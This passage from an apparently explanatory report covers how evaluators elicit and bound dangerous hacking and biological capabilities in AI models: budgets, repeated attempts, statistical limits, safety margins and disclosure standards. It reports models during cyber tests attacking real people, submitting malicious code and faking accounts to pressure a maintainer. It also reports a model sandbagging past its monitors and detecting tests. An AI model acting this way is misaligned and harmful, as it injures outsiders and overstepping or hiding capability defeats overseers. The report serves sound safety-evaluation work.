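| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Several short runs do better than one long run only if each is long enough to complete the task. Splitting the token budget helped on HealthBench once the total reached about 23,000 tokens, but on SWE-Bench Pro it took at least 23 million. The advantage also shrank with newer models, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

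Evaluators should try both long runs and many short ones, since an attacker can choose whichever works. A long run will probably do better at breaking into a company network, which takes dozens of steps that depend on one another. Someone looking for any exploitable flaw in a large collection of public code may prefer thousands of short runs.

Counting any success in ten attempts also assumes that the attacker can recognise it. A hacker usually can, because the password works or the file opens. A novice with ten protocols for making a toxin may not know which is right, and trying them all would take money, materials and months. That person would miss most of the extra 28 points on HealthBench. The team made the same assumption even in the runs without feedback, where any correct submission counted. When it scored only the first or last submission, results fell on most benchmarks. They fell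 furthest on HealthBench, where models would find a good answer and then replace it with a worse one.

Evaluators should likewise match the feedback in a test to what a real attacker would get. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit answers raised its score by 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right and by 9.3 points without it. A hacking test should normally include such feedback because real computers provide it. But a biology test that immediately reveals whether a protocol would work provides information that a real attacker could get only from a laboratory.

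### Learning from failed attempts

Real attackers also change their approach after a failure. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, tested five ways to improve a hacking agent without outside knowledge or a stronger model:

- running it again until an attempt succeeds
- allowing more steps in each attempt
- having the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure
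- fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts
- having the model redesign its scaffold and keep the versions that do best on practice tasks

The researchers used 36 challenges from a hacking competition for high-school students. In a single attempt of up to 20 steps, the agent solved 58 percent of them on average. The researchers then allowed eight GPU-hours, which could mean one high-end chip running for eight hours, costing less than $36. The best method was rewriting the agent's instructions, which needs only one extra call to the model after each failure. It raised the success rate to above 81 percent, a relative increase of more than 40 percent.

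It beat simple repetition, which matters because repetition is what evaluators usually measure. They often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c out of n recorded attempts succeeded, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 3 successes in 12 attempts, pass@5 is about 84 percent.

The formula assumes that the attacker learns nothing from one attempt to the next. If an agent has a 5 percent chance of success on every attempt, ten attempts give it a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If each failure instead raises its next chance by five percentage points, ten attempts give it a 97 percent chance. Real agents won't improve that steadily, but an evaluator who measures only independent attempts will miss any improvement. Wei and colleagues compared seven earlier evaluations,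 including tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK and US governments. Several varied the number of attempts or steps, but none tried any of the other three methods.

How much an attacker can learn this way depends on the target. Someone who has downloaded a program can attack a copy on their own computer, reset it and try again thousands of times without anyone noticing. But a live network keeps a record of failed attempts, and may lock an account after a few wrong passwords, block the attacker's address or alert the staff. Wei and colleagues therefore allow only one attempt against such a target, so any improvement has to come beforehand.

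An attacker can prepare by studying the target and practising on a replica. The team imitated this by fine-tuning the model on 33 of its own successful attempts at practice challenges, which improved its results on challenges it hadn't seen. Doubling the number of passes through the same examples made its attempts more alike, so repeating them helped less. This kind of preparation also uses far more computing power than rewriting a prompt. On a small budget, most of the extra danger was to targets that an attacker can reset, so averaging the results for these targets with the results for those that can't be reset will misrepresent the danger to both.

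Current models are unlikely to show the same gain. The team used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a small open-weight model that was already old by frontier standards, and the challenges were easy. A model that solves nearly everything on its first attempt can't improve by 40 percent. But the methods need little compute and no expert, so an evaluator has little excuse for leaving them out, at least on tasks the model still fails.

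### What an extra dollar buys

Tokens are an awkward unit for comparing attackers, because a million tokens from one model can cost many times more than a million from another. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (July 2026) set their limits in dollars instead. They gave models three runs at each of 39 professional-level hacking challenges, and also calculated how many each model would have solved if every run had stopped at $0.80.

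| | Stopped at $0.80 per run | Up to $2.10 per run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% |

The open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash came close to GPT-5.5's performance by making far more tool calls, averaging about 145 per run compared with about 21 for GPT-5.5. An attacker can therefore make up for a weaker model by letting it work for longer, and a test limited to 50 tool calls would miss this.

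Extra money helped much less with defence. The same researchers had models answer 31 questions about recorded break-ins by searching through computer logs. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0 to 73.9 percent. Agents that had missed the crucial record tended to spend the extra money on more searches that didn't help. Extra spending sometimes helped defence more, as GPT-5.5 gained about seven points on the same test when its limit rose from $0.80 to $2.10. Some models may also have seen the answers in training, since the questions are old and public and three of the models earned about half the points without looking at the logs.

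An evaluator can also set a budget using cost per success, which is the total dollar cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI describes this measure, which the security company Irregular proposed. Cost per success is high when the limit on each run is very low, because very short runs rarely succeed. It falls as the limit rises, then climbs again when most of the extra money goes into runs that have already gone wrong. A criminal who wants as many victims as possible for the money would set the limit near the point where cost per success is lowest.

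An evaluator who stops there could miss an attacker who wants one particular victim. At the $0.80 limit, DeepSeek v4 Flash cost $1.03 for each challenge it solved. At the $2.10 limit, the average rose to $1.45, so the extra solutions cost about $4.60 each. That is worse value, but the price wouldn't deter someone planning to hold a hospital to ransom.

Refusals can matter more than any of these budgets. Kassianik and colleagues counted a refusal as a failure, so Claude Fable 5, which refused all 117 hacking runs, scored zero. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of the 117 and scored 9.4 percent, then scored 87.2 percent after the researchers' account passed one of OpenAI's verification checks. The researchers point out that other things may have changed between the two sets of runs. Even so, a larger token budget would not have corrected the 9.4 percent score.

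### Rich attackers and poor ones

A test at a single budget represents only one kind of attacker. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a wide range of budgets, to show what almost anyone could do at the low end and what a well-funded group might manage at the high end.

The budgets that evaluators call large are still small by a criminal's standards. In AISI's March results, models solved about 8 percent of hacking tasks with 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. Those runs cost about $10 each, which a teenager could afford. An evaluator would need a much larger budget to find out what a gang with $50,000 could do that a teenager could not. In one test that AISI cites, a model used up to a billion tokens to make progress on rebuilding existing software, work that would take an engineer weeks. Even a billion tokens would cost less than $1,200 at the highest price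 AISI paid for its hacking runs.

Falling prices also change which attackers can afford a given run. If the cost per token halves every year, a run that costs $1,600 today will cost $100 in four years. For an open-weight model, the evaluator should treat the result of an expensive run today as a forecast of what poorer attackers will be able to do.

### The cost of realism

Almost every attacker has internet access, so a test without it gives the model less than a real attacker would. AISI used to run its hacking tests with open internet access and some safety filters off, to match an attacker's tools. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff had run one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.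 Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 was responsible in nine of the 10, out of 43 runs with that model.

In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer had not agreed to take part in a test. AISI (2026) says in its October account that nobody was harmed, but it still treats the incident as serious.

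AISI's researchers later recreated the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often concluded, for bad reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly. An evaluator therefore can't rely on the model to work out where the test ends.

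A test that is meant to be offline may still be connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but an outside partner's tests had connected them by mistake.

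AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the July incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI resumed most of its testing about two months later, after tightening internet controls, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs the tests. The delay was also a setback, because developers kept releasing models in the meantime.

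The tighter controls could also make under-elicitation worse. A model that can't download a published attack tool may fail at a step that any competent criminal would get past in minutes. Evaluators can supply some of what is missing, such as offline copies of documentation and code libraries, or simulated websites and people. They could also have a staff member approve each outside request. All of this takes staff time and may well cost more than the tokens.

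Full access can also overstate a model's ability, because a model with web search may find a published solution instead of working one out. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A real attacker would use published solutions too, but a solution to a practice challenge won't help them attack a hospital. The safest arrangement is probably to restrict internet access, provide generous offline tools, and widen the safety margin to cover what a real attacker could look up.

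## Deciding when to stop and how much margin to leave

An evaluator can always try another prompt, build another scaffold or buy more tokens. In practice, evaluators stop when they run out of ideas, when extra spending no longer helps, or when they have collected enough failures to support a statistical claim. Each reason for stopping supports a different conclusion about the model.

### Running out of obvious fixes

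METR's 2024 guidelines are still a usable guide to the first case. Under these guidelines, evaluators improve the model's performance on a set of practice tasks, then measure it on separate test tasks. They sort the failures by how easily someone could fix them.

| Type of failure | Example | On practice tasks | In the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses | Fix it | Fix it, or count the run as a success |
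| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it | Leave it |
| Tradeoff | The agent checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Look for a fix that also suits other tasks | Leave it, or treat it as spurious |

A spurious failure is one that an attentive person could spot and correct without expert knowledge. Such failures also tend to recur in the same direction. A model that always underestimates the difficulty of its task has a habit that a little training could probably remove, but one that errs in both directions may be bad at judging difficulty.

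Under METR's recommendations, evaluators can stop once they have fixed every spurious failure and dealt with the other major causes of failure. If new causes keep appearing, they can stop after addressing the five most important. The number five is arbitrary, and METR calls its recommendations "reasoned guesses".

Meeting this rule shows that one team ran out of obvious fixes. A weak team runs out sooner than a strong one, and may label a failure real because nobody on the team knows how to fix it. The guidelines include some checks on this. If the model often fails easy tasks, the elicitation is suspect. Evaluators can also test their procedure on a "password-locked" model, which hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password, and see whether they can recover the ability without the password.

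METR asks evaluators to declare at the end that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators go further and require developers to publish the assumption that their elicitation was adequate, justify it, and let outside experts review the justification. If the experts found it inadequate, development would stop. Barnett and Thiergart think a developer may be able to justify the assumption for misuse, because evaluators can fine-tune the model and work without its safety training while the public can't. They see no current way to justify it for a model that might cause harm on its own, since evaluators would then have to find the true limit of its abilities.

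### When the curve flattens

Evaluators can also stop when a larger budget adds little to the score. They calculate the growth at the cap, meaning the largest budget they tried:

growth = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

Growth is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in budget. If a model scores 60 percent with 5 million tokens and 62 percent with 10 million, growth is 2 / log₁₀(10/5), or about 6.6 points. The score is still rising, so the evaluator has not found the most the model can do.

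McFadyen and colleagues used this formula for their one-point threshold, which is strict for a small test. With 71 hacking tasks and five runs of each, just two extra successes in the second half of a model's budget are enough for its performance to count as still rising.

A flat curve can mislead in the other direction. A model that scores zero at both 5 million and 10 million tokens shows no growth, even if it would finish its first task at 12 million. A limit on the number of steps can also flatten the curve.

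An evaluator deciding whether to raise the token limit can look at how the failed runs ended. On McFadyen and colleagues' mathematics, medical and software engineering benchmarks, at least 92 percent of unsolved runs ended because the model kept giving much the same answer. More tokens probably wouldn't have helped those runs much, though a different scaffold might have. On the command-line benchmark, about a third of the runs without feedback used up their tokens, which is a good reason to raise the limit there.

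METR's example protocol for testing autonomous abilities sets the budget for a task to at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do it. For a task that takes a professional eight hours at $100 an hour, that is at least $1,600, whereas the 50-million-token runs in AISI's hacking tests cost about $10. An attacker who can hire a person has less reason to spend more than that person's wage on the model. But a criminal may be unable to find an expert willing to help at a normal wage, so the budget could still be too low.

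### What zero successes rule out

If all n independent tries fail, the calculation used earlier for 0 out of 20 hacking tasks gives the highest success rate, p, that the evaluator can't rule out with 95 percent confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

An attacker who makes K tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Substituting the value of p gives the highest chance the evaluator has failed to rule out:

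1 − 0.05^(K/n)

If the evaluator and the attacker make the same number of tries, K/n is 1. Even if none of the evaluator's tries succeed, the upper bound on the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 95 percent, so the evaluator has ruled out almost nothing.

| Evaluator's failed tries for each try by the attacker | Attacker's chance of success could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
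| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 28 | 10% |
| 298 | 1% |

These are upper limits. A model with no ability at all would produce the same record, so an evaluator who relies only on the count can't distinguish it from a model at the limit. The EU Code's duty to match misuse actors is therefore a weak guarantee if a developer reads it as requiring only equal numbers.

The cost of testing depends on what limits the attacker. If alarms on a hospital's network would stop a gang after five tries, the evaluator needs about 142 failed tries, which would cost around $1,400 at AISI's price. If only money limits the gang and it has $50,000, the evaluator needs about $1.4 million. K, the number of tries, also has to cover every attacker the developer is worried about, so ten gangs with $50,000 each would raise the cost to $14 million.

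### Learning more from each failure

Evaluators can get stronger evidence from fewer runs by dividing the task into stages. In a method Phuong and colleagues introduced in 2024, the evaluator runs the model several times from the start of each stage, as if it had already completed the earlier ones. On one four-stage task, two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at every stage.

Forty failures on the whole task would rule out only success rates above 8.8 percent, at 97.5 percent confidence. If the model must pass four stages in one go, forty failures at each stage would rule out overall success rates above about 0.088⁴, or one in 16,600, because the chances of passing each stage are multiplied together.

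How many attempts by an attacker this covers depends on whether the attacker keeps their progress after a failure. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) used the same 40 failures to calculate how many attempts an attacker could make before the chance of completing the task might exceed 1 percent. They counted each try at a stage as one attempt. The result is at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, but 10 if the attacker keeps their progress. With 100 attempts and progress kept, the same failures are consistent with a chance of success as high as 98 percent.

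Hackers often keep some progress when a step fails. For example, a stolen password still works unless somebody notices and changes it. An evaluator who assumes that every failure forces the hacker to start over could therefore badly overstate what the test has ruled out.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in the stage method. The prepared starting points may differ from the situations a model gets itself into, and the model may find a route that skips a stage. Their calculation also assumes that, whatever happened earlier, the chance of passing a stage never exceeds the limit set by the evaluator's tests, so it doesn't cover an attacker who learns. They cite Højmark and colleagues, who found that stage-based estimates can understate how often a model completes the whole task.

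Partial progress is worth recording, even without a formula for turning it into a safety margin. If two models both fail to take over a network, one at step 3 of 32 and the other at step 31, the second should have a much wider margin.

An evaluator can also have an expert help a stuck model and measure how much help it needs. Phuong and colleagues measured this in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. If the expert had to make ten such choices for the model, it needed ten bits of help. A model choosing at random would get all ten right about once in 1,024 attempts. A model that needs three bits is much closer to success than one that needs 50, although both fail alone.

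### Extrapolating from rare events

Safeguard tests allow another approach, because a prompt that usually gets a refusal may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured that chance for each prompt instead of only recording whether one answer was harmful. They then used the ten highest chances in a set of 100 to 1,000 prompts to estimate the highest chance among tens of thousands.

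The evaluator converts each prompt's chance p of getting the harmful answer to a score, −log(−log p). Among the most effective prompts, this score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The evaluator fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it.

Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast for the most effective prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but that is a wide error when the forecast is 2 percent and the true value could be 20 percent. The forecast was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the prompts.

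The largest forecasts covered sets of prompts about a thousand times the size of the test set. These forecasts assumed that attackers would draw prompts from the same source as the evaluators and wouldn't adapt after a refusal. Real attackers do adapt, so the method is better suited to a crowd of casual users than to one determined person. Forecasting also takes much less computation for someone who can read the model's internal probabilities, since outsiders may have to sample each prompt hundreds of times.

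### Failures that nobody has seen yet

Software testers face a similar problem with fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to try to make it misbehave. Böhme (2018) asked in *Assurance in Software Testing* what a fuzzing campaign guarantees if it finds no bugs, and when it is safe to stop.

One answer uses the Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists can use to judge how many animals belong to species they haven't yet seen. The chance that the next observation is of a new kind is roughly

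number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations.

If many kinds of failure have turned up only once, others have probably not turned up at all. Suppose testers run an AI agent 200 times and see 12 kinds of failure exactly once. The chance that the next run shows a new kind is about 6 percent (12 divided by 200). *STADS* (2018), a paper on fuzzing, treats each path through a program as a species. The chance that the next input finds a new path is then an upper bound on the chance that it reveals a new vulnerability.

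The estimate depends on how finely the tester sorts the failures. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies the estimate to language models' outputs, notes that counting paraphrases as separate kinds raises it. A tester who lumps different failures together would lower it and could stop too early.

Testers can also fool themselves by checking the estimate after every run and stopping the first time it looks good, because a lucky streak will eventually produce a low figure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) introduces a bound that remains valid however often the tester checks. It works like a series of bets that new failures have become rare. The bettor loses money on each new failure and earns some on each run without one, and the tester stops when the winnings are too large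 to blame on luck.

Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 recorded sessions of coding agents, with 538 kinds of failure. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to show with 95 percent confidence that the next session had less than a 10 percent chance of revealing a new kind of failure. A version that relied partly on a cheap, imperfect judge of failures needed only 896 carefully checked labels but 8,943 sessions.

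Ten percent is still a lot for a popular product. If customers run a million sessions a day, roughly 100,000 could show a failure that nobody saw in testing. The estimate also doesn't account for how serious the failure is, and it is valid only if the test sessions resemble ordinary use or differ from it in a known way. Attackers deliberately look for the rare cases, so the estimate is more useful for accidents than for attacks.

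### When a hundred tries are really one

The zero-success formula requires independent tries, and evaluators rarely have as many as they think. A thousand runs can all fail for the same reason, such as a scaffold that lacks a tool every task needs, just as the laboratories that evaluated Infineon's chips shared a blind spot. A red team's whole campaign also counts as a single try.

Prompts written from the same template are a milder case, because a model that refuses one is more likely to refuse the others. Kaur corrects for this by dividing the number of prompts by

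1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between their results. If 250 prompts come from ten templates, with 25 prompts each and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The evaluator has the equivalent of about 74 independent prompts. After a clean result, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 4 percent instead of 1.2 percent. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation and recommends a fuller statistical model where the grouping matters.

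The formula also understates how likely attackers are to succeed if they learn from their failures, so an evaluator should let the model learn from its own failures before starting to count tries. If the model is deliberately holding back, no number of tries is enough, because it will fail the extra ones on purpose too.

### Setting the margin

A safety margin covers the difference between what the evaluators measured and what an attacker might achieve before the next test. Under METR's protocol, the evaluator adjusts the measured score for later elicitation or training and compares the adjusted score with the danger level. The evaluator also repeats the tasks until the whole 95 percent confidence interval is below that level, correcting for having looked at the results along the way. If the interval doesn't fall below that level, the developer treats the model as dangerous.

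The growth formula gives a rough allowance for attackers who can spend more than the evaluator did:

growth × log₁₀(attacker's budget / test budget)

If scores keep rising by 6.6 points per tenfold increase in budget, an attacker with 20 times the budget would score about 8.6 points higher. The assumption of steady growth becomes less reliable the further the evaluator extrapolates.

Better scaffolds and prompts need a separate allowance, because they can raise the score without extra spending. The best way to estimate this allowance is probably to test a model from a year ago with today's methods and see how many points it gains over its original result. METR suggests checking margins by comparing the projected score with what the model later achieves, or by asking another team to beat the first team's result. If the projections keep falling short, the evaluator should widen the margin.

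In 2024 METR thought that if a model's score on METR's tasks corresponded to less than an hour of human work, even a version trained with four times the compute was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe. Frontier models passed that level long ago, so this threshold can no longer clear them, and developers need a margin they can justify for each danger they test for.

### When to test again

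The margin also determines how soon the developer should retest. If better elicitation raises scores by about four points every six months and the margin is eight points, the developer should retest within a year, and earlier if it needs time to act on a bad result.

Some companies' policies include triggers for reassessment, such as Naver's three-month rule. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy called for a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated improvements in elicitation. Anthropic used calendar time for the latter because it had no better measure of progress.

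A fixed retesting schedule is easy to check but can be too slow. A new scaffold, a sharp fall in prices, or a decision to let customers fine-tune the model might use up the whole margin in a week. A developer could rerun a small set of practice tasks whenever one of these happens, and repeat the full test if performance improves more than the developer had allowed for.

Retesting a model is much less useful once its weights are public. Taking down the download or releasing a safer version doesn't remove the copies people have already made, and an attacker can apply each new scaffold or fine-tuning method to those copies.

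The margin for an open-weight model has to cover the whole period when someone might want to misuse it. That period may end when a better model is freely available, because the old one then adds little to what attackers can do. But a developer publishing the weights can't know when that will happen.

### From attacker to verdict

In this example, a developer wants to know whether its new model would help the ransomware gang described earlier, which has $50,000 to spend, lock a hospital's patient records. The developer plans to sell access to the model through a guarded interface but is also considering publishing the weights. The example and all its figures are invented.

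The developer sets two limits before testing. The gang's chance of success must be no more than 10 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The model's average progress through the attack, plus a safety margin, must be below 55 percent of the steps. At that level, two older models had begun to complete whole stages occasionally.

The gang must get into a hospital's network, reach the patient records and lock them. Two of its members have broken into company networks before, so the evaluators assume the gang can complete the first stage without the model, and they test only the other two. They estimate that one serious try at a stage costs $2,500, so the gang can afford 20 tries. Police advise that hospitals often fail to notice an intruder, so the evaluators also assume that the gang keeps its progress after a failed try.

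The evaluators spend three weeks on practice networks with a helpful-only version of the model, and let it rewrite its instructions after each failure. One tool has been cutting off long outputs, so they class this as a spurious failure and fix it. The model also loses passwords when the scaffold summarises its earlier work, and adding a notes file solves that. But it keeps making mistakes about how permissions work on the network, and no prompt or scaffold they try helps, so they treat this as a real failure. Once they have dealt with the five main causes, the remaining failures have little in common, so they begin the final test.

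The model fails all 55 tries at each stage. In the worst case consistent with this record, its chance of passing either stage is

1 − 0.05^(1/110), or about 2.7 percent.

The gang needs two successes in 20 tries, and at that rate its chance of getting them is just under 10 percent, so the model meets the first limit. If the evaluators had stopped after 20 failures at each stage, the gang's chance could have been as high as 43 percent. The 110 tries cost $275,000, while testing the whole attack with 28 times the gang's effort would cost $1.4 million.

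On average the model completes 42 percent of the steps in a stage, compared with 41 percent at half the budget. That is a gain of 3.3 points per tenfold increase in budget, so the score is still rising and the margin has to allow for further gains. The evaluators assume that the price of tokens halves every year and that better scaffolds add four points every six months, as they did over the previous six. They calculate one margin for six months in which the model is available only through the interface, and another for four years in which its weights are public.

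| | Interface, six months | Open weights, four years |
|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 42 | 42 |
| Cheaper tokens | 0.5 | 4 |
| Better scaffolds | 4 | 32 |
| Fine-tuning by attackers | 0 | 6 |
| Chance variation in the test | 3 | 3 |
| Score with margin | 49.5 | 87 |

Adding the allowances is crude, because a better scaffold might make fine-tuning more or less useful. The result for the interface is 5.5 points below the limit. For open weights, it is so far above the limit that a more careful calculation would probably not change the answer.

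The developer releases the model through its interface and keeps the weights private. It schedules a retest in six months, or sooner if a new scaffold raises the model's score on the practice networks by more than four points.

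## Reporting the effort and having it checked

Suppose the developer in the hospital example announces that its new model would give a ransomware gang little help. A regulator or hospital manager who reads only that conclusion has to trust the developer. The table lists what they would need to know to judge the claim, assuming five people ran the test.

| What to report | In the hospital example | What a reader can check |
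|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Four people, three months, $50,000, two experienced intruders | Whether real gangs are stronger |
| Model version and access | Helpful-only version of the model on sale | Whether refusals or an early version lowered the score |
| Tools and scaffold | Command line, notes file, instructions the model can rewrite | Whether a gang could download something better |
| Spending and attempts | 55 tries at each of two stages, $2,500 a try | How high a success rate the failures rule out |
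| Staff | Five people for three weeks, two of them penetration testers | Whether the team could match the gang |
| Score curve | 41 percent of steps at half the budget, 42 percent at the full budget | Whether more spending would help |
| Remaining failures | Mistakes about network permissions | Whether someone else knows a fix |
| Limits set beforehand | 10 percent chance of success, 55 percent of steps | Whether the developer moved the line afterwards |

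All of this fits on a page, and leaving out one row can make the others misleading. For example, the 110 failed tries would mean very little if the model had no command line.

### A checklist and a declaration

Developers usually describe their tests in a model report, also called a system card. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed 28 criteria for these reports after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The criteria cover benchmarks for chemical and biological risks, though most would also suit hacking tests. Each has a minimum requirement and a stricter one for full credit.

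On elicitation, a developer must say which versions of the model it tested and whether it released any of them. It must also say which safeguards were on and whether the testers tried to get past them. It must list its elicitation methods, such as prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning. For full credit, it must describe them in detail and give the limits on tokens or running time.

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented report in which six researchers work on elicitation for eight weeks, with 120 hours from specialist red teamers and 40 from outside experts. The six researchers alone put in 240 person-days, almost ten times the usual CSPN budget. But a developer can get full credit for its elicitation methods without reporting any staff hours. This is a serious gap, because readers can't compare testers with attackers unless they know how much skilled labour went into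 the test.

The invented report also shows why one score is not enough. The model scores 47.3 percent under standard conditions, 52.6 percent with a better scaffold, and 63.7 percent with larger limits as well and only the best of five answers counted. A reader who saw only the first figure would underestimate the model by 16 points. But developers can skip such comparisons and still get full credit if they explain why.

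STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, covers only how a test is reported, so a developer could follow it perfectly and still run a poor test. Outsiders could at least see from the report that the test was poor.

METR's 2024 guidelines require evaluators to read every test run in which the model fell short and write down why it failed, so that an outsider can check their explanations against the transcripts. The evaluators must also declare that they know of no easy way to greatly improve the model's performance and that their safety margin is large enough.

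The declaration about improvements is weaker than it sounds, because evaluators only have to be unaware of any approach that would predictably produce a large gain within a week. A team that hasn't kept up with the field can therefore sign it truthfully. METR also accepts that another team might try 100 strategies and find one that produces such a gain. The declaration is more useful later, because if someone doubles the score with a well-known scaffold, the evaluators will have to explain why they didn't try it.

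### What developers disclose

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all came out before the standard existed. None of the three reports fully described elicitation or stated concretely what results would have changed the company's conclusion about the model.

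Even the best-documented test in the o3 report met, fully or partly, only 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. The equivalent counts were 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies could improve a lot by copying one another, since 16 of 23 criteria were at least partly met somewhere in the three reports. Reed and colleagues chose companies that already disclosed a relatively large amount, so the rest of the industry was probably doing worse. They also had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

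In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on AI risks, compared eight companies' disclosures with the EU Code's rules on elicitation. It found relevant details for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and none for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Those five may have done work they didn't publish. But three of the models concerned (Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 and GLM-4.6) have downloadable weights, so nobody can recall them if the testing was too weak.

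The three companies that gave details differed in how useful those details were. Google DeepMind reported that its tests of AI research ability compared 43 runs of 45 minutes with 16 runs of two hours. Both add up to about 32 hours, so a reader can see how the model did with many short runs and with fewer long ones. OpenAI said it used custom training, scaffolding and prompting where relevant, but didn't specify which tests got which.

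OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes the kind of curve readers need, plotting test results against the number of attempts. The attackers in these tests adapted their prompts to the model's answers, and the model passed at n attempts only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. The tests left out the product's outer safeguards, such as classifiers that screen conversations, so they measure only one layer of protection. Readers would also need to know the cost of each attempt to work out how much an attacker would have to spend.

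OpenAI also keeps a dated log of changes to the card. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the original test wrongly. Every developer should keep such a log, because other people may already have quoted the old figures.

The card's most important disclosure may be about sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without being caught. The news site Forkast reports that in 41.1 percent of samples at high reasoning effort, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found signs that Astra had detected the test. Neither result shows that Astra sandbagged in its ordinary tests, but both make a low score harder to trust. They matter less for hacking, because OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the company's Critical level, and more elicitation could not have reversed that finding.

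Anthropic has disclosed when its safety judgements were close. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to make novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. About three months later, in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again said its judgement on biological risk was somewhat uncertain. It added that METR's outside tests agreed with its low estimate of the risk from automated AI research. The weight of that agreement depends on how much time and access METR had.

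### Academic papers

Policymakers also learn about AI from academic papers, which often leave out basic facts about their tests. *Frontier Lag*, an audit of this literature, began with 112,303 records published between January 2022 and April 2026 and kept 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning.

The median paper tested models well behind the best available at the time. The gap was about 10 points on an index of general ability from the research group Epoch AI, or 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This gap was growing by about four points a year. Yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested.

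Only 18 percent of the papers available in full gave the date of the test, so the auditors had to estimate most dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on Epoch's index, the median gap was only 3.5 points. It is therefore much more certain that there is a lag than how large it is.

The papers also reported settings poorly. Among those on models that can reason at length before answering, only 21 percent of full texts and 2 percent of abstracts disclosed whether reasoning was on. Without this information, readers can't tell whether turning reasoning on would fix a failure. The audit doesn't show that the papers' conclusions were wrong, because nobody reran the tests with better models or settings. The audit proposes a 13-item checklist for journals to enforce and funders to require.

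### What access lets an outsider conclude

An outside evaluator can check more than a reader can, depending on what the developer allows. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish access to the model, information about it, and time, and combine these into three access levels (AL).

| | Model access | Information | Business days | What the evaluator can conclude |
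|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, including from a helpful-only version; the model's written reasoning; filters on or off | System prompt, outline of the training data, details of safeguards, the developer's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 | Whether the model has obvious dangers or weaknesses |
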